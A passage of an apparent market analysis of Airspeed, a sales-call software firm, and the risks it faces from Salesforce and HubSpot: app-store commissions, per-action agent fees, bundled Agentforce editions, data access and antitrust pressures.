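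Makers of older kinds of software have also faced new costs. In 2025 Salesforce pushed Fivetran, which copies data between business systems, and other companies to sell through its app store, a change that added a 15% commission, according to Shopifreaks' *Salesforce raises fees for apps that tap its data* (2025). Fivetran thought the change had more to do with revenue than security. According to Salesforce Ben's *Fivetran vs Salesforce Dispute*, Salesforce said its checks on outside apps were a security measure and its access policies hadn't recently changed, but it acknowledged adjusting the price of its connector programme.

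Such fees could take much of Airspeed's income from a customer. Salesforce charges $0.10 for each action by its own agents, under the system explained in its *Flex Credits*. If it charged the same for five updates after each of 2,000 calls a month, the fees would come to $12,000 a year, while a customer with 20 reps at $750 each would pay Airspeed $15,000. This is close to a worst case, because the new charges apply to the MCP server and Airspeed's sync may use another connection. A 15% commission would come to only $2,250.

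Salesforce can also compete on price, even if it doesn't charge Airspeed anything. Martech Notes' *Salesforce launches Core, Advanced and Max editions with bundled Agentforce AI* (2026) reports that on 3 September 2026 Salesforce launched editions that include its Agentforce agents and Slack. The agents look free to a sales director whose company already pays for one of these editions, so Airspeed has to be good enough to justify a second contract and another security review. For this reason, Sacra considers the CRM owners the most serious long-term threat, even where a specialist's product is better.

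The CRM's owner may also be able to read more data than outside vendors can. The setup steps in Salesforce's *Enable Agentforce Pipeline Management* include Einstein Activity Capture, the email-logging tool that Glyphic's software couldn't read in May.

### Calls, and a choice of CRM

Airspeed's best defence is that much of the useful information starts outside the CRM. The finance manager said "probably" on a video call, and Airspeed can record that call without Salesforce's permission. If Salesforce cut off access, Airspeed could still summarise calls, coach reps and draft follow-up emails. But it would lose the CRM sync and the deal-stage trigger, and connecting calls to the right deal would be harder.

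This defence is weaker now that CRM suppliers analyse calls themselves. Salesforce's setup steps also include its own conversation intelligence, so a customer can keep both its calls and its CRM data with one supplier. When Airspeed writes a call summary into HubSpot, a customer can ask Claude about it there without opening Airspeed. The full transcript is still more useful than the summary, especially when someone needs to know exactly what a buyer agreed to.

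Airspeed's support for both Salesforce and HubSpot is most valuable to companies that use both. If the expense-software firm uses Salesforce and buys a competitor that uses HubSpot, Airspeed could keep the two teams' calls in one place while they decide which CRM to keep. Neither Salesforce nor HubSpot has much reason to make that easy. A firm with only one CRM benefits less, though it could switch CRMs more easily later if its call history stayed in Airspeed.

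CRM owners also take risks when they restrict access. CX Today's *Salesforce Is Not the Only Tech Provider Blocking AI Tools* reports that the software company Celonis is suing SAP over alleged blocking and that Meta's restrictions have led to antitrust trouble. LeMagIT's *Dreamforce 2026* (2026) warns that Salesforce's many pricing models could cause friction with customers who combine AI from several suppliers. HubSpot has let both Claude and ChatGPT change records in its CRM.

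That makes higher fees more likely than a complete ban, at least at Salesforce. Few companies would change their CRM just to keep their call software, so Airspeed would have little bargaining power if fees rose. It would have to pay the increase itself or pass it on to customers who may already have Salesforce's agents in their subscription.
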